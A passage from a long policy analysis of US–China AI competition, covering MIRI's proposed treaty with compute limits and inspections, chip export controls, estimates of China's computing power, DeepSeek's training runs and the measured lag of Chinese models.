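Some AI researchers think both governments should make that offer because the danger that worries them most would cross borders. If a developer in either country lost control of a system far more capable than people, China and the United States would be equally exposed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, holds the starkest version of this view. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its proposed treaty starts from the claim that if "anyone, anywhere" builds a superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe.

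### Why stopping one country might not help

How much a one-sided limit reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe depends on whether American and Chinese systems would fail for the same reason. Suppose each country's programme has a 10% chance of ending in a catastrophe for everyone. If the two chances are independent, the total risk is 19%, and export controls that completely stopped the Chinese programme would cut it almost in half, to 10%. But both programmes might fail because nobody knows how to make a superhuman system do what its developers intend. In that case the total risk is 10% whether one programme continues or both do, so stopping China's would not reduce it.

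MIRI's view is close to the second case, but with a much higher probability. Most researchers are less pessimistic. In a 2023 survey, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, once AI outperforms people at every task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's governance team, cites this survey and argues that even a 10% risk is far more than governments accept from nuclear power or any other industry.

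The same reasoning counts against a halt by the United States alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up. They conclude that a halt has to start with both countries and then extend to everyone else.

### Limits on training

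The idea of a treaty limit on compute is a few years old. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) already contained a draft text for a moratorium on dangerous AI development. MIRI's draft, published in November 2025, runs to more than fifty pages with its commentary and sets three limits:

- Nobody may carry out a training run of more than 10^24 FLOP.
- A run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs approval in advance. The developer must show its code and data to a joint technical body and use only methods on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site must both consent in writing.
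- Models that already exist may receive at most 10^23 FLOP of further training.

Smaller runs need no permission, and the technical body can make exceptions, for instance for medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

These limits are strict. The 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, six times the maximum, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that maximum. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives this uncertainty as the reason for setting the thresholds low. It cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which obliged the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for a limit below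 existing levels.

A fixed limit also becomes less strict as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, so the technical body would have to cut its limits by two-thirds every year to hold abilities steady. The draft lets owners keep up to 16 H100s unmonitored. At that rate, the allowance would shrink to five chips after one year and to less than one after three, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

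The proposal therefore adds a ban on research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and faster AI chips. Governments would interview specialists and track where they work. The paper acknowledges that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". The US government already claims a comparable power under nuclear secrecy law over ideas that private citizens come up with, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that power is constitutional.

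Without the research ban, the limits would probably be effective for a few years. With it, they could last longer, but governments would have to police the research of thousands of people, which is much harder than counting chips.

### Registered chips and foreign inspectors

Every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to be in a declared facility. Within 120 days, each member would give the technical body a register of these clusters, listing the location, type and number of the chips and their serial numbers where available. Members would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. A broken chip would still count until inspectors certified its destruction. Companies would keep ownership of their chips, though some would have to move small clusters into larger facilities and use them remotely.

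The paper sets the limit at 16 H100s because that many, costing about $500,000 in 2025, would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. It also acknowledges that small clusters are hard to find. In its timetable, governments locate clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day and clusters of more than 100 by day 100, but take two years to find the rest. The 120-day deadline is therefore unrealistic for the smallest clusters.

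A party that cheated by hiding a cluster of 1,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in under 12 days, assuming 8-bit numbers and chips running at half their peak speed. The same cluster would need more than three years to reach 10^26 FLOP, the Diffusion Rule's threshold for model weights. A low limit thus gives the other side time to discover a violation while it is still small.

The procedure for investigating suspicions is weaker. A government that suspects a secret site can ask for a "challenge inspection". If the treaty's executive council agrees by consensus, the host must open the site within 24 hours. The council's initial members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The procedure is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. The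 draft treaty would work better against cheating if it included the same rule.

The proposal relies instead on each country's own intelligence services. The technical body would have to pass everything it learns to both governments, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers. A later section covers whether inspectors and satellites could find a hidden cluster. The proposal also argues that cheating makes little sense, since a secret superintelligence would endanger the country that built it as well. That deters a government that shares this view of the risk, but one that expects to control the system would still be tempted.

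### States that stay out or leave

A third country could build what the two leaders had renounced. To prevent this, the draft sets a presumption of denial for sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to states outside the treaty. Sales of AI chips between members carry a presumption of approval, which gives governments a reason to join. Non-members could still rent chips in members' monitored data centres, although the draft suggests that this could be banned too.

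Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would keep export controls but aim them at countries that refuse to join, with China helping to enforce them. They cite the American chip controls as a precedent. The treaty's controls would be as one-sided for those countries as the present ones are for China. They would justify the controls by the danger to everyone, and members would at least accept the same limits themselves.

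If sanctions and other pressure failed, a member could take "protective actions" against anyone, inside or outside the treaty, it credibly believed to be developing superintelligence. These range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. The council would review each action, and the draft forbids using one to seize territory or change a government. The threat of such actions might deter a small state, but it is much less credible against a state with nuclear weapons. An attack based on mistaken intelligence could also start a war of the kind arms control is supposed to prevent.

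Leaving the agreement would be nearly as hard as staying out of it. A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to surrender or disable its large clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. No other member could safely force the United States or China to comply. The researchers mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters, but leave them out of the draft.

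### Who controls the inspectors

An organisation that can read developers' training data, halt their work and track researchers could abuse its position. Commercial secrets might leak, or a government might use the research ban to silence critics. The draft contains some safeguards. Inspectors may not remove data or storage devices, and the system logs their access. The technical body's director can change a limit immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The council can also dismiss the director.

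Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. That is a fair answer if someone would otherwise build a superintelligence soon. Anyone who doubts this will compare the new organisation with ordinary regulators and find its powers extraordinary.

The two governments above the agency would have even more power. At first, only they could amend the treaty, while other members could only make recommendations. Each could block almost any decision. This would protect both from an agency that oversteps, but it would give the rest of the world little say and could leave the agency unable to act.

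### Milder designs

*New AI safety treaty paper out* summarises a less drastic treaty. Above a compute threshold, developers would need audits of their models, information security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause a project if the risks were unacceptable. A developer that passed could continue above the threshold, so this treaty depends on auditors recognising danger in time. MIRI's draft sets a hard limit because MIRI doesn't think anyone can do that yet.

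In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence that requires no agreement and that they believe already exists among the leading AI powers. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, as they call it, any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first by cyberattack and in extreme cases by striking its data centres. Their strategy also includes measures to keep dangerous AI from rogue actors, for which chip controls are a natural tool, and efforts by each state to strengthen its own economy and armed forces through AI.

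This would restrain both countries without requiring either to trust the other or admit inspectors. But a threat works best when everyone knows what will trigger it, and nobody has agreed on what counts as an aggressive bid. One government might attack a harmless project, or fail to notice a dangerous one that looked like ordinary business. MIRI's draft relies on the same threat as a last resort, but under it both governments would know beforehand which training runs were forbidden.

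The July 2026 open letter "Pacing the Frontier" asks for much less. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that employees of the leading companies want Washington to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for slowing AI down if that becomes necessary. The signatories include Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Willison (2026). The letter sets no threshold and, as Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* points out, does not ask anyone to slow down now.

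Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter is good evidence that many insiders want the option of a coordinated slowdown. But people can sign it without agreeing on what the limits should be or when to use them, so it only weakly supports MIRI's treaty.

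Scher and colleagues also outline a gradual route to the treaty they propose. The two governments would begin with joint declarations and research on verification, then open secure communication channels, exchange confidential lists of data centres and notify each other of very large training runs. Trial inspections and binding limits would come later. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises against taking smaller steps first, on the grounds that the situation is already out of control. But the early steps would be useful even to governments that never went further, and they would require little of either side.

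### Export controls beside a treaty limit

American supporters of the chip controls usually say openly what they expect to gain. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on competition with China, said the remote-access rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). The table compares the US controls with MIRI's draft.

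| | US export controls | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Companies that sell, move or host the chips, in order to limit Chinese and other restricted users | Every member state and the companies on its territory |
| What it caps | The chips a Chinese company may buy, or rent abroad, without a licence | Training runs at 10^24 FLOP and unmonitored clusters at 16 H100s |
| Whether China must consent | No | Yes, and so must the United States |
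| What each side receives | The US protects its lead; China may receive some licensed chips | Each receives the other's restraint, a right to check it and easier trade in monitored chips |
| Who checks | BIS, exporters and data-centre operators | American and Chinese inspectors, a joint technical body and both countries' intelligence services |
| What follows a breach | Penalties for companies and possible loss of American supplies | More monitoring, surrender of chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes |
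| How it ends | The US can relax or repeal it at any time | No end date; both governments must agree to relax it, and a state that leaves gives up its large clusters |

### One cluster under both systems

Suppose a data centre in Norway has 2,000 H100s and rents 750 of them to a Chinese company. The 750 chips have a combined TPP of about 11.9 million, just under the remote-access rule's limit of 12 million, and make up less than half of the site. According to WilmerHale, BIS counts a Chinese company that rents more than half of a site as its main user, and BIS says its older rules already restricted such a company's access. If the site had only 1,000 H100s, renting out the same 750 could therefore break the rules.

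The operator of the larger data centre would need a licence to add ten more chips, but the Chinese company can train any model there. Under the assumptions of Scher and colleagues, it would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 16 days, and it could continue for a year without telling BIS anything about the model.

If an American company rented the 750 chips instead, the 12 million threshold would not apply. The company could also rent the other 1,250, or 100,000 more elsewhere, and no export rule would limit the size of its training run. Neither company would have to show that its model was safe.

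Under MIRI's treaty, the customer's nationality would make no difference. Norway, as a member, would have to declare the data centre, and inspectors would monitor it. Both companies could use the 750 chips to run existing models. A training run on those chips would reach 10^22 FLOP in less than four hours, so almost any serious run would need approval, and neither company could go beyond 10^24 FLOP. They could train an existing model further for only about 37 hours.

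The American and Chinese companies would each also need a signature from the other country's inspector. The draft lets either inspector refuse but sets no clear standard for refusing. A government could hold up a harmless project to gain an advantage in a trade dispute, much as both now use export licences. Requiring inspectors to give reasons, and allowing a quick appeal to neutral experts, would reduce that risk.

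American critics would object that the United States, as the leader, would give up more than China. Scher and colleagues agree, and list the loss of the American technological lead among the treaty's drawbacks. China would give up large training runs too, but it would gain easier access to American chips. The United States would probably lose less than they suggest, at least at first. It would mainly lose the chance to extend its lead, because American companies could continue to run the best existing models on the largest stock of chips, while the limits would keep Chinese developers from training models as good.

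The United States would sacrifice large economic and military gains by accepting limits only if its developers could control the next generation of models. Otherwise, the limits would keep them from being the first to cause a disaster.

The treaty's terms also depend on existing models being safe to use. Scher and colleagues thought when they wrote the draft that running such models would not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. By September 2026, Amodei was warning that AI had begun to speed up its own development. If a model can do that, a country could get closer to the forbidden systems by running it, without a new training run. Inspectors would then have to check what the 750 chips were being used for, as well as whether they were training a model. Scher and colleagues concede that this would be more intrusive and might be impossible.

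## China's computing power and AI models under the controls

Supporters of the controls and supporters of a treaty both assume that a developer with fewer chips will fall behind. After four years of controls, Chinese companies own a small fraction of the computing power that American companies do, yet most measurements put their best models less than a year behind the best American ones. It is hard to say how much of either gap the controls caused, because American developers also have more money to spend and were ahead before the controls began.

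### Where the computing power comes from

Chinese companies bought many of their chips lawfully, before a rule took effect or in the gaps between rules. These include A100s, A800s, H800s and H20s. Nvidia says they also include a limited number of the nearly 880,000 H200s and comparable chips that BIS approved in 2026. Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still relied mainly on Nvidia, according to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* by Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI.

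Smugglers have also brought AI chips into China. Trade data for 2024 and 2025 are consistent with over $3 billion of smuggled chips passing through Malaysia alone, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Chinese chipmakers, led by Huawei, supply a growing share of the domestic market, but Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

The amount of computing power that Chinese companies rent is the least certain figure. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates it at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. Researchers use this unit to add up different chips, dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. An H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100, but the unit ignores memory speed, so totals understate how useful China's H20s are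 for running trained models.

### How large the gap in computing power is

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. The estimate covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips bought by customers in mainland China. Each of the largest American cloud companies owned more computing power than all of these customers combined, and China's share had been falling.

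*China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an older Epoch estimate that gave China about 15% of the world's AI computing power and the United States about 70%. The newer figure counts chips by owner, so some of the apparent drop from 15% to 5% may come from the change of method. Tao also cites an official Chinese figure of 788 billion billion 16-bit operations a second for June 2025, which equals the peak speed of about 800,000 H100s. That is roughly in line with the newer estimate. King, using Epoch's data, puts worldwide sales since 2022 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, and 5% of that is 1 million.

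The main American cloud companies own about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents, 16 times as many as Chinese companies own. But the American companies also rent out their chips. If Chinese companies rent 670,000 H100-equivalents from them, they can use about 1.7 million in total, and the ratio falls to roughly nine to one. If they rent 9 million, they can use more computing power than the American companies have left for themselves and all their other customers. That is hard to believe, and King offers it only as an upper bound. She concludes that nobody outside the cloud companies knows how many Chinese companies actually rent.

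The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that with no chip exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026. The higher figure applies if developers use 4-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia's Blackwell chips can do especially fast. IFP estimates that unrestricted H200 sales to China would reduce the advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on how many chips Chinese companies bought and how widely developers used 4-bit arithmetic.

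The real 2026 falls between these scenarios, since some chips have reached China both with and without licences. The low end of 1.2 also assumes very large purchases. Still, the calculation indicates that Washington's licensing decisions can change the ratio more than anything Huawei is likely to do soon. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* similarly estimates that even if Huawei made two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, which the Council calls very aggressive assumptions, it would produce only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in the first year and 2% in the second.

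*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that sales at the maximum of 890,000 H200s would raise China's processing power by more than 250% over its projected 2026 baseline. This baseline is probably the computing power China would otherwise add in 2026 rather than its total stock, because 890,000 H200s would not quite double a stock of a million H100-equivalents. BIS approved almost that number of H200s, so a policy change of a few months came close to undoing much of the shortage the controls had produced, but few of the chips arrived.

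### DeepSeek-V3 and its $5.6 million

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, is the usual example of a Chinese developer succeeding despite the controls. Its technical report of December 2024 on the V3 model says that it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s for about 2.8 million GPU-hours. That is 57 days. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives:

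6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The figures are consistent with one another, so there is no need to assume a hidden cluster to explain the final training run. Spread over 2.8 million GPU-hours, this compute comes to about 330 trillion operations a second for each chip, or a third of the H800's peak speed on 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high, so it used less than a third of the chips' capacity.

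Training V3 cost $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, and the low figure startled investors. DeepSeek's report states that this covers only the official run, not earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the price of buying the chips. The Russian outlet CNews reports that, by DeepSeek's account, the later reasoning model R1 cost $294,000 to train. That sum excludes the $5.6 million because R1 started from the finished V3. If DeepSeek had close to the 50,000 chips that Amodei mentioned, the V3 run used about 4% of them.

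DeepSeek's V3 is weaker evidence that the controls failed than many people thought in early 2025. DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which Nvidia could lawfully sell to China for almost a year. The 2022 rule had restricted the H800 only by making its connections to other chips slower than the H100's. DeepSeek's engineers largely overcame this restriction by writing their own communication software and reserving 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for moving data, which left fewer for arithmetic. Some of that work would have been necessary on H100s too, so the 20 units overstate the rule's effect.

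The 2026 remote-access rule would not have stopped V3 either. It allows up to 12 million TPP of rented chips without a licence, and at 40% of peak speed a training run of V3's size would take about four months on that many chips.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He also estimated that Chinese developers needed up to four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because of weaknesses in their training methods and data. DeepSeek's V3 model suggests that the company closed much of this efficiency gap within months. Later events support Liang's account of the chip shortage, although he had some reason to exaggerate it if he hoped for help from Beijing. DeepSeek delayed its next model in 2025 after failing to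 train it on Huawei chips, which officials had encouraged it to use, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025).

### What DeepSeek used in 2026

Two months before DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, an unnamed senior Trump administration official alleged that the company had trained its new model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek got the chips, according to The Straits Times' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the circumstances, according to The Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*.

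In November the research group UnemploymentLabs, led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, published technical evidence. Before training, a developer fills a model's weights with random numbers that software generates from a starting value, or seed. A GPU divides this job among its processing units, so the same seed arranges the numbers differently on chips with different unit counts. Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H800, have 132 units, and Blackwell chips have 148 or 152 (Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*). Training barely changes some of the original numbers, such as those for words that never appeared in the training data. Anyone with the published weights can therefore search for the seed and type of chip that reproduce those numbers.

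UnemploymentLabs found traces of Blackwell chips in six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. A Blackwell B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights from DeepSeek's V4 Flash, the smaller version of V4, while an H100 reproduced none. The result was reversed for V3, where an H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values, which fits DeepSeek's statement that it used H800s. The Russian article *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports that the method also gave the right answer for 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

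This is good evidence that someone created V4-Flash's starting weights on a Blackwell chip, but weaker evidence about the months of training that followed, because a developer can create the weights on one machine and train them on another. The group says its findings don't establish where the chips were or whether anyone broke export rules (The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026)). Renting Blackwell chips abroad was apparently legal at the time. No outside group has fully repeated the tests on physical chips, and the public code did not include data for the larger V4-Pro, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026). The claim that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Blackwells remains an allegation.

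Soha also reports that the newest models the group examined from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun still had traces of Hopper chips, and that Meituan says it trained a model entirely on its own specialised chips. The hardware Chinese developers can get evidently varies a good deal.

### How far behind the models are

Evaluators usually express the gap as a lag, the time from an American model's release until the release of a Chinese model that does about as well on the same tests.

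The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. Its method resembles the marking of an exam on which some questions are harder than others. It gives each model an ability score θ and each task a difficulty score δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI (2026) estimates the ability scores that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, using a scale on which 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than 12 times V4 Pro's. On a task that GPT-5.5 solved nine times out of ten, V4 Pro would succeed about four times out of ten. V4 Pro performed much like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

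DeepSeek's own results put its model only about two months behind, compared with the eight months that CAISI found. Much of the difference came from the choice of tests. On a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a programming test that CAISI had built and kept private, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or by accident, so private tests deserve more weight. CAISI also chose its tests before seeing the results. Like BIS, CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that it may have a political agenda. But its estimate is close to those of other evaluators.

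Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks in its own index, puts the current gap between US and Chinese models at six to seven months (Ahmed, 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*). In January 2026, it had calculated an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only models' hacking skills, using 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and attacks on simulated company networks. In July 2026 it found that on the short tasks GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.AI), matched American models released four months earlier. On the networks, it matched American models released almost seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the lag was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI was comparing open-weight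 models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, though both open models in the July tests were Chinese. AISI warns that the result does not predict whether open models will match the large jump that two American models made in April.

| Evaluator | Chinese models | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, reported by Ahmed | Best at the time | Many benchmarks combined | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, some tests private | About 8 months |
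| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, seemed to some people to close the gap. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in tests of front-end coding (building what users see on a website). A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of its hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, whereas the best American models did so on 20 tasks on average. In the larger simulated network attack, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. The assessment was preliminary and did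 not estimate the lag in months. K3 is probably level with American models in some fields and well behind in others, so a single number cannot describe the gap well.

Evaluators also disagree about the trend. CAISI's data show the US lead growing, the Artificial Analysis index shows a roughly steady gap, and AISI found a narrowing gap in hacking. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, reports that the gap has shrunk to a record low of about 3%. But a 3% difference in test scores may represent a week of progress or a year, especially on tests where all good models score close to full marks. The evidence supports a lag of roughly four to eight months for much of 2026, but not a confident claim about whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

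### Why the models are closer than the computing power

A sixteenfold difference in chips and a lag of several months are easier to reconcile than they seem, because AI developers' resources grow so fast. Suppose that the compute in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, the long-run rate that Sastry's group reported, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of three a year. Together, they make a developer's "effective" compute grow twelvefold a year. A follower with the same algorithms and 1/R of the leader's compute is then behind by

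lag in years = ln R / ln 12

If R is 16, the lag is about 13 months. A lag of eight months corresponds to an R of about five. The growth rates are rough estimates, but at almost any plausible rates, a large disadvantage in chips means a delay of months to a year or two.

R should also be smaller for the largest training runs than for the countries as a whole. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that most of the world's AI computing power probably goes to uses other than those of the top developers. A Chinese company can devote its chips to one ambitious model, while American chips are spread across serving customers, recommending videos and many competing projects. UnemploymentLabs guesses, with little confidence, that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on about 4,500 Blackwells. That would be equivalent to roughly 10,000 H100s, or 1% of the computing power Epoch estimates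 Chinese companies own. A country with very few chips by American standards can still have enough for several runs of that size.

Chinese developers have also found ways to use less computing power. DeepSeek's V3 uses only about a twentieth of its parameters for each token, so DeepSeek could train a large model with the computing power needed for a small one. The shortage of chips probably encouraged such work, but American developers also wanted cheaper models and could read DeepSeek's papers.

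Distillation, or training on a better model's outputs, lets a developer benefit from the compute used to train the better model. Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation campaigns, which it attributed to Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.AI and other Chinese developers. Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3 and credits changes to the model's architecture. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another House committee found that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models".

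The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the resulting models improved, and both Anthropic and the committees want tougher policies towards China. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible explanation for K3's uneven results. Such results would be expected if Moonshot had copied skills that American models readily display but could not copy those they usually refuse to display, such as writing exploits. Moonshot may also simply have trained less on hacking.

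The timing of releases also affects the measured lag. CAISI compares publicly released models, so it doesn't count a system that an American company uses internally for months before release, or never releases. A Chinese developer that publishes as soon as it finishes will therefore look closer to the frontier than it is. The lag also shrinks when a strong Chinese model appears and then grows by a month every month until the next one, so an evaluator who tests only new flagship models will tend to find the gap near its smallest.

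Benchmarks don't measure how many customers a company can serve. A shortage of chips may limit that number, or how long a company's models can work on a problem, before it affects test scores. IAPS expects that H200s would allow Chinese developers to deploy AI on a scale they can't manage now. Yet in AISI's comparison, tasks that cost $12.50 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $0.28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at advertised prices. V4 Pro is evidently cheap to run, but its price doesn't show how many customers DeepSeek could serve at that rate.

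### Separating the controls from other causes

Chinese-linked companies applied for 3.4 million chips when Washington opened a route for sales in 2026. This is the best evidence that the controls have reduced China's supply, because companies wouldn't apply for millions of chips they could already buy elsewhere. China's falling share of the world total is weaker evidence, because American companies have increased their spending on data centres so much that China's share would have fallen even under free trade. Beijing has also caused part of the shortage by discouraging purchases of the H20 and H200.

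The chip shortage is harder to connect to the lag in Chinese models. If Chinese developers had been free to buy Nvidia's best chips since 2022, their models might now be level with American ones, or they might still be several months behind because American companies had more capital and experience. Comparing the lag before and after October 2022 would not settle this, since the release of ChatGPT the following month set off a worldwide rush of investment. V3 shows that DeepSeek could do a great deal with 2,048 chips, but it doesn't show what the company would have built with 20,000.

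The remote-access rule may provide a better test because it affects some Chinese developers more than others. Moonshot trains on rented chips and prefers overseas providers. An unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* says the company expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas access entirely. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027. The source adds that computing capacity in China could not make up the difference. Moonshot has already dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

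American developers have tightened their safeguards against distillation at the same time, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the new rule. Z.AI planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed that date. One source blamed the safeguards in part and said the rule could push the release into 2027. The rule took effect only on 19 November and gives existing data centres until February to get licences, so it can explain little of the delay so far.

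In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests a way to tell the two causes apart. Safeguards against distillation, he says, mainly affect post-training, the refinement of an existing model, and so would slow intermediate releases first. Limits on rented chips would mainly affect the long initial training runs behind new flagships. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, while the much larger GLM-5.5 was still late. A shortage of compute would produce this pattern, but one company's releases over a few weeks are very weak evidence.

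A stronger comparison would follow several developers through 2027. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more than others on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. If their flagship models are late while those of companies with enough chips in China are on time, lost access to rented chips is the likely cause. If every Chinese developer slows down equally, the safeguards or another shared cause would be more plausible. The comparison will be weak if BIS licenses most of the large rentals or if Moonshot finds enough smaller ones in Europe, where it is already looking.

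Few Chinese developers have published figures as detailed as those for V3. A record of the training runs they postponed or made smaller for lack of chips would show the effect of the controls better than the models they finished. The prices Chinese companies pay for restricted chips would also be informative. A large premium over the American price would mean that the controls were still causing a shortage, and a shrinking premium would mean that other sources were filling it. One of those sources is Huawei, which has been working with Z.AI and DeepSeek on systems for training, and Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for it. If these systems can sustain long runs at close to Western performance, a developer that loses its rented Nvidia chips will have an alternative.

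## China's chip industry: held back or pushed forward

When the United States blocks Nvidia from selling chips to China, Chinese companies turn to Huawei. Jensen Huang and those who agree with him therefore say the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency. But the United States and its allies also restrict the machines and memory Huawei needs to fill those orders. In 2026 Huawei could not meet demand, mainly because it was short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

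### What Huawei and SMIC can make

Huawei's main AI chip in 2026 is the Ascend 950. It performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Epoch AI, roughly half the speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei designed one version, the 950PR, to process users' prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. The 950PR reads 1.6 terabytes a second from memory. The 950DT, due in the last quarter of the year, has the same processor but reads 4 terabytes a second, which makes it better for generating answers. Nvidia's H200 has higher arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth than the 950DT. Even the H20 has 2.5 times the 950PR's memory bandwidth, though less than a third of its arithmetic speed.

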